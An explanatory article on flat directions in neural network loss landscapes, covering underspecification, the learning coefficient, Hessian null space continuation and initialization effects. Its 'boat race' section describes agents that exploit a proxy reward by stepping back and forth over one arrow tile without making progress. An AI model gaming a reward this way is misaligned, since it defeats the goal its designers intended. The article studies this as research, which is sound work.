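# Flat directions in a low-loss basin and what fixes a network's behavior along them

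## What the training loss fixes and what it leaves open

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Its weights are the adjustable constants in that formula. The training loss measures how badly the outputs match the training data, and training is the search for weights that make it small. A flat direction is a way of changing the weights that leaves the training loss unchanged. Large networks usually have a great many flat or nearly flat directions, so many weight settings fit the training data about equally well, but they may behave differently on inputs unlike that data. Factors other than the loss determine which of these settings a training run reaches. The usual candidates are the starting weights, the length of training, the optimizer, a penalty on large weights, and any earlier training.

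Current systems have an enormous number of weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese language model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to its maker, Kimi. The standard way to set the weights is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each step computes the gradient and moves all the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. With two weights, the landscape is a surface over a plane, which is enough to show most of what matters about flat directions.

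### Two weights and one training example

Take a model whose inputs are pairs of numbers. Given (x₁, x₂), it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its only weights. The training data consist of one input, (2, 1), with the target 5, and the training loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(2w₁ + w₂ − 5)²

A perfect fit requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, which is one equation in two unknowns. The weights (2, 1), (3, −1), (1, 3) and (0, 5) all satisfy it. They lie on the line (2, 1) + a(1, −2), where a is any number. Moving along this line leaves the output unchanged because raising w₁ by a adds 2a and lowering w₂ by 2a subtracts 2a. The line is the model's zero-loss set, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Each point on it is an interpolating solution.

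Away from the line the loss rises, and how sharply depends on the direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this. First derivatives give the slope, and second derivatives give the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Here the Hessian has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) at every point on the surface. Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (10, 5), which is 5 times (2, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −2) gives (0, 0). These two directions are therefore eigenvectors of the Hessian, and their eigenvalues, 5 and 0, are the curvatures along them. A step of length s away from the line along (2, 1) raises the loss by 5s²/2, and a step of any length along (1, −2) leaves the loss unchanged.

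For the input (1, −2), which is not in the training data, the model's output is w₁ − 2w₂. On the solution line, this equals (2 + a) − 2(1 − 2a) = 5a. With a = 0 the model predicts 0, with a = 1 it predicts 5, and with a = −100 it predicts −500. All three models fit the training data perfectly, so the data contain no evidence about the output for this input that a better method could extract.

The training loss fixes the model's predictions on some new inputs but not on others. Any input can be written as p(2, 1) + q(1, −2), and the output is then 5p + 5aq. For the new input (4, 2), q is zero, so every solution predicts 10. For (3, −1) the prediction is 5 + 5a, where the 5 is the same for every solution and the 5a varies. How much the solutions disagree depends on how much of the new input lies along (1, −2), a direction in which the training inputs had no component.

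The counting argument for the line also applies to networks. Each data point imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that if a network has n weights and d data points, with n larger than d, its zero-loss set generically has dimension n − d. The two-weight model is the case n = 2, d = 1. At a typical point of the zero-loss set, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The theorem assumes that the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, and "generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty, but Cooper also showed that it is not empty for a standard feedforward network with a suitable smooth activation function and a last hidden layer at least as wide as the number of data points.

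Cooper wrote in 2018 that networks in practice commonly have orders of magnitude more weights than data points. For language models this is often false. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 1 trillion weights and 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining text, and every token is something to predict, so counting equations doesn't guarantee flat directions. A language model also can't reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences could have continued in several ways. Flat directions can still exist for other reasons. Some equations may be redundant. If the two-weight model received a second training input, (4, 2) with target 10, it would have as many data points as weights, but a would be exactly as free as before. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace zero eigenvalues in networks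 to this kind of redundancy, where the effects of different weights on the outputs are linearly dependent across the training data. Other directions are only nearly flat, with a curvature so small that training barely moves the weights along them, and some are flat because of how the network is built.

### Three kinds of flat direction

If the two-weight model stored its first weight as a product, w₁ = uv, then doubling u and halving v would change both stored numbers but leave the model's output the same on every input, including the training input. Such a change is a symmetry of the model. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the symmetries that occur in common architectures in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The best known involves a single neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. If that function is ReLU, which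 keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive factor α also multiplies its output by α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the resulting rule that scaling the incoming weights and the constant by α and the outgoing weights by 1/α leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

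Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged, but the swap is a jump between separate points in weight space, not movement along a flat direction. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, add more symmetries. In the original attention design, two weight matrices, for "queries" and "keys", affect the output only through their product, so one can absorb any invertible matrix and the other its inverse without changing the output. If the matrices are 128 columns wide, this gives 128², or 16,384, flat directions for one attention head. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, on AXRP, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls scaling symmetries "boring", and he is right as far as behavior is concerned, because moving along them cannot change what a network does.

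Moving along the direction (1, −2) in the two-weight model, by contrast, keeps the output on the training data but changes it elsewhere. This corresponds to what Zhao and colleagues call a data-dependent symmetry, which preserves outputs on a given batch of data but not necessarily on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a less artificial example. It fits a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give growth of 0.2 per day, and the early curves coincide.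 But in the first epidemic each case infects three others at the start and about 30% of the population is ill at the peak, while in the second each case infects 1.4 others at the start and the peak is under 5%. In the examples that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

There are also directions along which the outputs on the training inputs themselves change while the loss stays the same. With squared error, this can happen only when the loss is above zero, because zero loss fixes every training output. For example, suppose a model's outputs on two training inputs are w₁ and w₂, and its loss is ½(w₁² + w₂²). The loss is the same everywhere on a circle centered on the minimum, because the error on one input can grow as the error on the other shrinks. In this example, continued training would remove that freedom by moving the weights to the minimum.

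Some ties persist at the optimum because the training signal never specified the output. The main source is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a score called the reward. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* that a reward rarely determines the whole sequence of actions, so different policies (rules for choosing actions) can earn the same return. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the clearest case, a language model that receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a question has three correct answers, a policy that always gives the first earns an average reward of 1. So does a policy that gives the three with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, or with any other mix of probabilities. The objective is therefore flat over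 all policies that never answer wrongly.

Dymetman also analyzes a common way to break the tie, which is to penalize the model for straying from what it was before this training. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, the optimum approaches the old model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. That result holds when the network can represent this optimum exactly. When it cannot, which Dymetman takes to be the usual situation, he argues that a weak penalty tends to drive the policy toward a handful of correct answers repeated over and over, instead of toward that optimum.

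### Matching the data or matching a network

Two weight settings can have the same training loss but behave differently, so researchers also use a second kind of loss that compares behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues define the behavioral loss of a weight setting, relative to a given network, as the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the training inputs. This loss does not depend on the correct answers. Huang and colleagues use the same quantity, multiplied by one half, and call it the function-matching loss.

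In the two-weight model, the weights (0, 0) predict 0 for the training input, where the target is 5, so the training loss is 12.5. The behavioral loss relative to this bad model is zero along the whole line 2w₁ + w₂ = 0, which passes through (0, 0) parallel to the solution line and contains all the models that make the same wrong prediction on the training input. The behavioral loss is useful partly because any network is at a minimum of its own behavioral loss, even if its training stopped early. It also distinguishes policies that earn equal return through different actions, since the behavioral loss between them is positive. Equal behavior on the training data implies equal training loss, but the reverse is not true.

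Zero behavioral loss shows agreement only on the inputs used to compute it. Huang and colleagues, whose method compares networks on a finite "probe set", note that agreement on this set does not guarantee agreement on unseen inputs. In the two-weight model, with (2, 1) as the only probe input, the behavioral loss is flat along (1, −2). Adding (1, −2) as a second probe input makes both curvatures positive, so no flat direction remains. This requires only the given network's output on the new input, not a correct answer. A direction is flat relative to a set of inputs, so a claim that two networks "do the same thing" needs to specify those inputs.

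### The learning coefficient

Curvature is a crude measure of how much room there is around a solution. The function w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum and yet rises as soon as one moves away. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, has a finer measure, the learning coefficient. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version of it for a single solution. Draw a small ball around the solution and let V(ε) be the volume of those weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As the bound ε tightens, V(ε) shrinks, and in the simplest cases it shrinks like a power of ε:

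V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. In general, a power of −log ε also multiplies the right-hand side, but it does not affect λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so more of the nearby weights have almost as low a loss. In this theory, such a solution is simpler because specifying its weights to the required accuracy takes fewer bits.

The learning coefficient is defined using the loss over the whole population of data, so for the two-weight model we treat the single training example as the whole population. The loss is below ε when 2w₁ + w₂ differs from 5 by less than √(2ε), so the low-loss region is a strip extending a distance √(2ε/5) to each side of the solution line. At ε = 0.1, the strip extends 0.2 to each side and has an area of about 0.79 inside a disc of radius 1 around any solution. At ε = 0.025, it extends 0.1 to each side, with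 an area of about 0.40 inside the same disc. Dividing ε by four roughly halves the area, so V(ε) grows as the square root of ε and λ = 1/2. The strip has the same width everywhere, so every solution on the line has the learning coefficient 1/2, whatever its value of a.

The isolated minimum of w₁² + w₂² has λ = 1. Murfet's rule of thumb is that λ is half the number of squares in the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as half the number of weights that matter, which is 1/2 for the two-weight model. The rule works when the loss is quadratic in the directions that matter and exactly flat in the others. It fails for w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, where λ at the origin is 1/4. The curvature there is zero in every direction, so counting nonzero Hessian eigenvalues would give 0.

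The coefficient can also depend on the loss bound ε at which it is measured. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a single weight with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is very small. At loose bounds, the fourth-power term dominates and the volume behaves as if λ were 1/4. The quadratic term dominates only at very tight bounds, where λ rises to 1/2. Since real training stops at a finite loss, they propose measuring the coefficient at a chosen ε instead of taking the limit as ε goes to zero. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return.

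Neither the loss nor λ distinguishes one solution on the line from another. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bayesian theory turns a difference in λ between two solutions into odds between them. But the models with a = 0 and a = −100 have the same loss and the same λ, even though their outputs on the input (1, −2) differ by 500.

### Underspecification

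D'Amour and colleagues gave the practical side of the problem its current name, underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning fresh data of the same kind as the training data. This condition differs somewhat from equal training loss and is closer to what practitioners check before they release a model.

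Their best-known experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. On the ordinary ImageNet test images they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the corrupted ones. D'Amour and colleagues emphasize the spread, because if the copies had simply learned a wrong rule from the training data, they should all have failed alike. Arguably they mostly did, since all of them shared a drop of about 56 points and the seed changed the result by only a few points. On brightened images the standard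 deviation was only 0.3 points. The experiment shows that networks with equal test scores can behave differently, but it is weaker evidence about how large the differences usually are.

Later results vary in the same way. Among models of similar accuracy, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds settings where ambiguity, the share of cases that receive conflicting predictions, reaches about 50%. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats differences between seeds as large enough that researchers need more evidence before declaring one model better than another. Larger language models seem more consistent. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that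 differed only in seed. The probabilities became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply. They slowly converged again in larger models, but never did in the smallest. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think the problem matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. Most alignment methods work by choosing training data, and if several solutions fit the data, good scores on similar data cannot guarantee that training found the intended one.

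In the two-weight model, the loss brings the weights to the line but doesn't determine a, which sets where on the line they end up. Gradient descent on this loss still returns a single pair of weights, with a definite a and a definite prediction for (1, −2), so something besides the loss must determine a.

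## Trained networks moved along their flat directions

In the two-weight model, changing *a* moves the weights along the solution line and changes the prediction for (1, −2). The low-loss region around a real network has no such formula, so Huang and colleagues trace it numerically with a method they call Hessian null space continuation. The method starts from a trained network, the anchor, and shifts the weights in small steps that barely change the outputs. Raghavan and Thomson (2022), in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths*, had earlier built connected paths of equivalent networks to train them on a range of objectives. Huang and colleagues wanted to know how much the networks around a single solution can differ.

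### The algorithm

The method keeps the function-matching loss, half the average squared difference from the anchor's outputs, near zero on a fixed probe set of inputs. At the anchor this loss is exactly zero, so its slope is zero too and no direction has negative curvature. Huang and colleagues usually count a direction as flat if its curvature is below a small fraction of the largest curvature, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ depending on the experiment. The walk then repeats these steps:

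1. Find the flat directions at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance along one of them.
3. Take a few gradient descent steps on the function-matching loss, which bring the outputs back toward the anchor's.
4. Keep the new weights if the loss is below a ceiling. Otherwise undo the move, shrink the step and recompute the flat directions.

A model whose output is the product uv shows why steps 3 and 4 are necessary. Suppose the anchor has u = v = 1, so its output is 1 and its flat direction is (1, −1). A step to (1.1, 0.9) gives an output of 0.99, because the curve uv = 1 bends away from the straight line. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 then moves the weights to (1.1045, 0.9055) and the output to 1.0001. The flat direction at this new point is (1.1045, −0.9055), so continuing along (1, −1) would slowly take the weights off the curve. The walk therefore also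 recomputes the flat directions on a schedule, even when no step fails.

The step can follow a random flat direction or head toward networks with some chosen property φ, such as dissimilarity to the anchor. To do the latter, Huang and colleagues compute the gradient of φ and multiply its component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by 1/(1 + λ/μ), where λ is the curvature in that direction and μ is the cutoff for flatness. A component with λ = 0 is unchanged, one with λ = μ is halved, and one with λ = 99μ shrinks to a hundredth of its size. In a test without this scaling, the network stopped working within a few dozen steps, even though they kept the restoring steps.

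Holding the training loss steady instead of the outputs would be closer to the question of what that loss leaves open. But ordinary training stops while the loss still has a small slope, and the effect of that slope builds up over a long walk. In a test on the memory task below, 300 steps in the worst flat direction raised the training loss about tenfold when the walk was meant to hold that loss steady, but the loss stayed within 10% of its starting value when the walk held the outputs steady.

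### A memory without fixed points

The first experiments use recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state, here a list of 64 numbers, from each step to the next. Three input channels deliver occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must hold the latest pulse on its channel, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations to remember. After ordinary training, each combination had its own stable fixed point, a hidden state that does not change while no input arrives. The eight points formed the corners of a cube.

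These networks have 4,611 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. Its eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between sharp and flat directions, so what counts as a trained network's "null space" depends partly on the choice of cutoff. If the cutoff is 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue, 37% of the directions are flat. If it is 10⁻³, 96% are.

During a random walk with the looser cutoff, the eight fixed points disappeared. After the walk, the network's hidden state keeps drifting when there is no input, but it stays within one of eight separate regions. It drifts mainly in directions that don't affect the outputs, so the outputs stay steady and accuracy remains above 99.9%. The number of fixed points also changed when Huang and colleagues steered walks toward different hidden-state geometry or dynamics.

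The networks behaved differently on inputs unlike the training data. As pulses became weaker than those in training, the randomly walked and dynamics-steered networks made errors before the ordinarily trained anchor did. Pulses stronger than those in training hurt only the randomly walked network. When pulses were rare, so that the networks had to remember for longer, the dynamics-steered network lost accuracy first.

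The walks kept the loss only loosely equal. Training stopped at a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but the walks allowed a loss of up to 10⁻², which is 200 times higher. To check whether the new solutions depended on this higher limit, Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the steered endpoints for 8,000 steps. The loss fell, but the networks kept the properties they had gained from steering and came no closer to the anchor. In a separate test, they trained new networks from scratch while penalizing dynamics similar to those of the networks already found. Two of the new networks had no stable fixed points and matched the anchor's accuracy, so a memory without stable fixed points doesn't require a worse fit.

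Another walk, steered toward silencing whole units, produced a network that still made no errors with 53 of its 64 units removed, so the task can leave most of a network unused. The anchor made errors after the first unit was removed.

### A vision transformer with different internals

The main image experiment uses a vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image. It has 22 million weights and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Its full Hessian would fill about two petabytes, so the method uses only products of the Hessian with single vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient. The walk held the network's outputs fixed on 512 photographs from another collection. These outputs total 512,000 numbers, while the network has 22 million weights, so at least 97% of the directions were exactly flat at the start.

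Huang and colleagues steered this walk toward different representations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers compute for each image. They measured similarity with CKA, a score that equals 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same pattern. The weights moved by 1.3% in norm, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 1%. Yet the resulting network had a lower CKA with the anchor than any of seven other trained vision models did, and lower even than a network with random weights. Random noise in the weights that lowered accuracy as much left CKA above 0.98, so the lost accuracy doesn't explain the change.

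Behavior changed far less. For comparison, Huang and colleagues repeated the last stage of the anchor's training with different seeds. They then tested all the networks on new ImageNet photographs and on three shifted test sets, one made of sketches. On individual images, the walked networks agreed with the anchor about as well as the reseeded ones did, and usually better. Networks can evidently behave similarly even when they compute their answers from very different internal quantities, so the distance between their representations is a poor guide to how differently they behave off-distribution.

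The agreement is still approximate, because the walk constrains the network only on its probe set. Walks steered with another similarity score, based on each image's nearest neighbors, kept the anchor's top prediction on about 85% of new ImageNet photographs and about 60% of sketches, which was worse than reseeding. Larger probe sets reduced the loss of accuracy on new images.

How much the predictions change also depends on what the walk holds steady. In another comparison on 512 labeled images, Huang and colleagues held steady either all 1,000 outputs for each image, only the loss on each image, or only the average loss. When CKA had fallen to 0.4, the networks still gave the anchor's top prediction on 99.3%, 87.5% and 79.3% of those images, respectively. Holding only the average loss steady, the quantity that training reduces, leaves the most freedom because a higher loss on one image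 can offset a lower loss on another.

Some published measurements of networks also depend on where a network sits along its flat directions. The Brain-Score benchmark rates vision models by how well their representations predict recorded brain activity. Huang and colleagues took the top model on the benchmark's neural leaderboard and steered its score for one region of the monkey visual cortex as low as 0.618 and as high as 0.719, while nearly preserving its outputs. That range of 0.101 is wider than the spread of about 0.075 across seven different architectures. The steered model's range shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites not used in the steering.

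### Agents with the same return

For agents, the method holds an estimate of the return constant while steering toward different actions. For each action in the recorded episodes, the estimate multiplies how much more or less likely the new policy makes that action by how much better than expected the action turned out. Because a changed policy gets into new situations, Huang and colleagues record new episodes every few steps.

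In one task, simulated flies must find the source of a wind-borne odor. The trained agent, the anchor, surged upwind when it detected the odor and swept from side to side after losing it. An alternative agent from partway along the walk instead followed the edge of the plume and swept less, with no loss of return. The alternative also did better in conditions absent from training. The anchor failed every episode with sparse odor or noisy wind, while the alternative found the source in some of them. When the wind turned by 45° mid-episode, the alternative succeeded more than twice as often as the anchor.

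On the plume task, moving along flat directions led to a more robust policy, but on the memory task it led to more fragile networks. The plume result comes from a single walk, and by its twentieth step the success rate had collapsed in every condition, including the one used in training. Agents can also move in different ways and get the same return. A simulated four-legged robot kept its return with a different gait, while random changes that altered its actions by the same amount reduced its return by more than half.

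### The boat race

The boat race comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments for testing the safety of learning agents. A boat moves one tile at a time around a ring-shaped track. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering any of four arrow tiles in the clockwise direction adds 3. The designers want laps, and they measure net clockwise progress with a separate score hidden from the agent. A lap takes eight moves and enters four arrow tiles, for a reward of 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Eight moves back and forth across the edge of one arrow tile enter it clockwise four times, so both strategies earn the same visible reward, or proxy.

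Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on the true return (the hidden score), and all ten learned to circle the track. They then moved each agent's weights for up to 120 steps, holding the proxy return steady while steering the agent toward different actions. The ten endpoints fell into two clusters. The three that differed most from their anchors stepped on and off a single arrow tile, which kept the proxy reward but made no net progress.

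The experiment shows only that small steps at a nearly constant proxy return can lead from racing to the exploit. The agents had trained on an objective that rewarded laps, but the walk dropped that objective. The true return fell to zero along those three paths, so the weights were not moving along flat directions of the loss that had produced the agents. An agent that continued to train on the true return would have met a penalty on the way.

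The experiment also doesn't measure how often training on the proxy leads to the exploit, but both papers have some evidence on that. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the visible reward, and both learned to dither instead of racing. Huang and colleagues used the true return for their anchors because agents trained on the proxy find the exploit without any walk. So ordinary training broke the tie in favor of the exploit, which the designers didn't want. A plausible reason is that random exploration finds a loop of two tiles sooner than a lap of eight, but it would take separate experiments to learn which goals reinforcement learning favors more generally.

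### How the flat share varies

Huang and colleagues measured how much of weight space is flat in 75 small image classifiers. The networks had five different widths, meaning the number of channels in the first stage, and were trained on between 7 and 100 classes. Each run stopped when the network classified every training image correctly. They counted a direction as flat if moving the weights along it by 1% of their norm raised the function-matching loss by at most 0.05. The share of directions that were flat rose with width and fell with the number of classes, but it was still large for the narrowest network on the hardest task.

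Part of this follows from counting. Holding C outputs on 512 probe images imposes at most 512 × C constraints, and each removes at most one flat direction. From the sizes of the networks, the smallest possible flat shares are:

| Width | 7 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.3% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 97.9% | 71.2% |
| 32 | 98.8% | 83.6% |
| 48 | 99.5% | 92.6% |
| 96 | 99.9% | 98.1% |

These floors depend on the size of the probe set. The full training set for 100 classes has 30,000 images, and holding 100 outputs fixed on each would impose 3 million constraints, more than the 2.7 million weights of the widest network. Counting weights and constraints would then guarantee no flat directions, and any that remained would have to come from redundancy among the constraints. The study also found that curvature along the walks generally rose with the number of classes and fell with width,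 so even the flattest available directions tend to change the outputs more on harder tasks.

### Nearby solutions and the ones training reaches

A steered walk is a search for unusual networks, so a network it finds isn't necessarily a likely result of training. On the memory task, Huang and colleagues compared the representations of ten anchors and forty more independently trained networks. All fifty had nearly the same representation, while the steered walks reached several times farther than the spread among them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes the same tendency on many neuroscience tasks, where separate training runs can reach effectively the same minimal solution.

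Size seems to strengthen this tendency. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and compared those that had reached similar losses. Larger networks were more alike in their weights, their dynamics and their performance on trials or delays longer than those in training. Wider image classifiers have a larger share of flat directions, so a larger flat share may go with less variety among trained networks. But the two findings come from different kinds of networks, and no one has yet measured both in the same networks.

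In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) analyze a linear recurrent network that receives a number and must output it after a delay τ. This imposes only one equation on all the weights, so many solutions exist. One stores the number in a single slowly decaying pattern of activity, so the output is also close to correct before and after τ. Another passes the number down a chain of units that delivers it to the output around time τ, which keeps the total activity low. Both solve the task, but at a delay of 2τ the first still gives roughly the right answer, while a chain of 20 units gives about a thousandth of it. Under some simplifying assumptions, Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small starting weights reaches a solution of the first kind.

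## Linear and kernel regression, where the starting weights decide

In the two-weight model, the starting weights alone determine where on the solution line gradient descent ends. The same is true of every linear model with more weights than data points, and approximately true of very wide networks. This doesn't hold for networks whose internal features change during training, although the starting weights still matter in other ways.

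### What gradient descent cannot change

Let r = 2w₁ + w₂ − 5 be the model's error on its one training example. The gradient of the loss is r(2, 1), so a step with learning rate η subtracts ηr(2, 1) from the weights. Suppose η = 0.1 and training starts at (1, 0), where r = −3. The first step adds 0.3 × (2, 1) and reaches (1.6, 0.3), where the error is −1.5. The second adds 0.15 × (2, 1) and reaches (1.9, 0.45), where the error is −0.75. The error keeps halving, and the weights approach (2.2, 0.6).

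Every step runs along (2, 1), so w₁ − 2w₂ stays at its starting value of 1. This is also the prediction for the unseen input (1, −2), so the trained model predicts 1 for that input only because the untrained model did. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2, 1) and predicts 0 for the same input.

The general proof applies to a linear model with output w · x and any differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through the outputs on the training inputs.

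1. By the chain rule, the gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that input.
2. Let n be a vector in the null space, so that n · x = 0 for every training input x. Then n is perpendicular to the gradient.
3. A gradient step therefore leaves n · w unchanged, and so does any number of steps.

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, write the end point of training as the smallest weights that fit the data, plus the null-space part of the starting weights.

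This end point is also the interpolating solution nearest the start. Call the start w₀, the end point w∞ and any other interpolating solution w′. The move from w₀ to w∞ is a combination of training inputs, while the difference between w∞ and w′ lies in the null space, so the two are perpendicular. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

|w′ − w₀|² = |w∞ − w₀|² + |w′ − w∞|²

and w′ is farther from the start than w∞ is. In the example, the squared distance from (1, 0) is 1.8 to (2.2, 0.6) and 2 to (2, 1).

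The proof assumes only that training uses plain gradient descent and that it converges. In the example, convergence requires a learning rate below 0.4. Plain gradient descent matters because weight decay shrinks the null-space part, and some other optimizers change it. Using mini-batches doesn't affect the result, because each example's contribution to the gradient is a multiple of its own input. Training longer or adding more data of the same kind doesn't affect it either.

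For nonlinear models, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018) prove an approximate version in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*. They assume that, near the starting weights, the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights changes little and has singular values between α and β. Gradient descent with small enough steps then reaches a perfect fit that is at most β/α times as far from the start as the nearest one. For the two-weight model this ratio is 1, so gradient descent reaches the nearest perfect fit. If the ratio is 10, the theorem still guarantees that the trained network stays near its start, but it barely narrows down which of the solutions there training will reach.

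### The spread across seeds

Suppose each starting weight is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance σ². The initial prediction for (1, −2) is w₁ − 2w₂, which has variance σ² + 4σ² = 5σ². After training, the prediction for an input p(2, 1) + q(1, −2) has variance 5q²σ², so predictions vary across seeds as much for (3, −1) as for (1, −2), because q = 1 for both.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a general formula for the variance of the predictions: the variance of the starting weights times the squared length of the input's null-space part. Experiments matched it with a median relative error of 1.9%. The formula matters because practitioners often train several copies of a network and use their disagreement to measure what can't be learned from the data. In the two-weight model, the standard deviation at (1, −2) is about 0.02 with σ =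 0.01 and about 22 with σ = 10, even though the training data are the same. Disagreement shows which predictions the data don't determine, but its size depends on the σ the programmer chose.

More examples along (2, 1) would not reduce the disagreement, because they don't constrain the weights any further. Young uses a hidden coin flip to prove a similar result about uncertainty in general. If the labels for one kind of input carry no information about the coin, no amount of that data can reveal how it landed, but a single label from another kind of input can.

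A related method, from *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), samples the flat directions directly. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights of one trained network and keeps only the part of the noise that, to first order, leaves the training outputs unchanged. This gives an ensemble without repeated training, but the ensemble's spread again depends on a noise scale that the user picks.

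### Wide networks and the function they start with

A network's output f(x) isn't linear in its weights, but for small changes it is close to linear:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, and it takes the place of the input x above. As a network gets wider, under the usual scaling of the weights, each weight has to change less to fit the data, and the approximation improves. A network that stays close to the approximation throughout training is in the lazy or kernel regime. The kernel is the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀), which measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another.

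*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) uses the resulting formula for the trained function. With training inputs X, targets Y and initial function f₀, it is

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

The second term applies the corrections for the initial errors on the training inputs to other inputs as well, to the extent that the kernel connects them. For the two-weight model, the kernel is the dot product. With starting weights (1, 0), the function has to rise by 3 on the training input. For the input (3, −1), it initially gives 3 and the kernel ratio is 5/5, so the whole correction carries over and the trained model predicts 6. For (1, −2), the ratio is 0/5, so training doesn't change the prediction.

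Kernels that fade with distance make the pattern easier to see. Suppose k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²), the initial function is 0.5 everywhere, and the only training example is x = 0 with target 1. After training, the output is 1 at x = 0, about 0.68 at x = 1, and 0.50 at x = 3. The function keeps its initial values wherever the training data do not correct them, so any randomness in those values also remains. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) uses this to compute, from a single model, the variance over infinitely many random starts.

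The starting weights also determine the kernel, and so how the network fills in the gaps between data points. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, derive this for a wide ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. Apart from a straight-line adjustment to the targets, the trained network is close to the function that, among all those that fit the data, differs from the initial function by the least squared curvature, weighted by position. If the starting weights and biases are uniform over suitable ranges, the weighting is constant and the difference is a smooth curve called a natural cubic spline. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, the penalty on curvature is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore fill the same gap differently because their starting weights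 come from different distributions, in addition to any difference caused by the random draws themselves.

### Removing the initial function

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, write the trained function of a lazy network as the sum of two parts. The first is the function that training would reach from a zero initial function. The second is the initial function minus the network's reconstruction of it from its values at the training inputs. In the example with input (3, −1), the first part is 5. The initial function is 3 there and its reconstruction is 2, so the second part is 1 and the trained function is 6.

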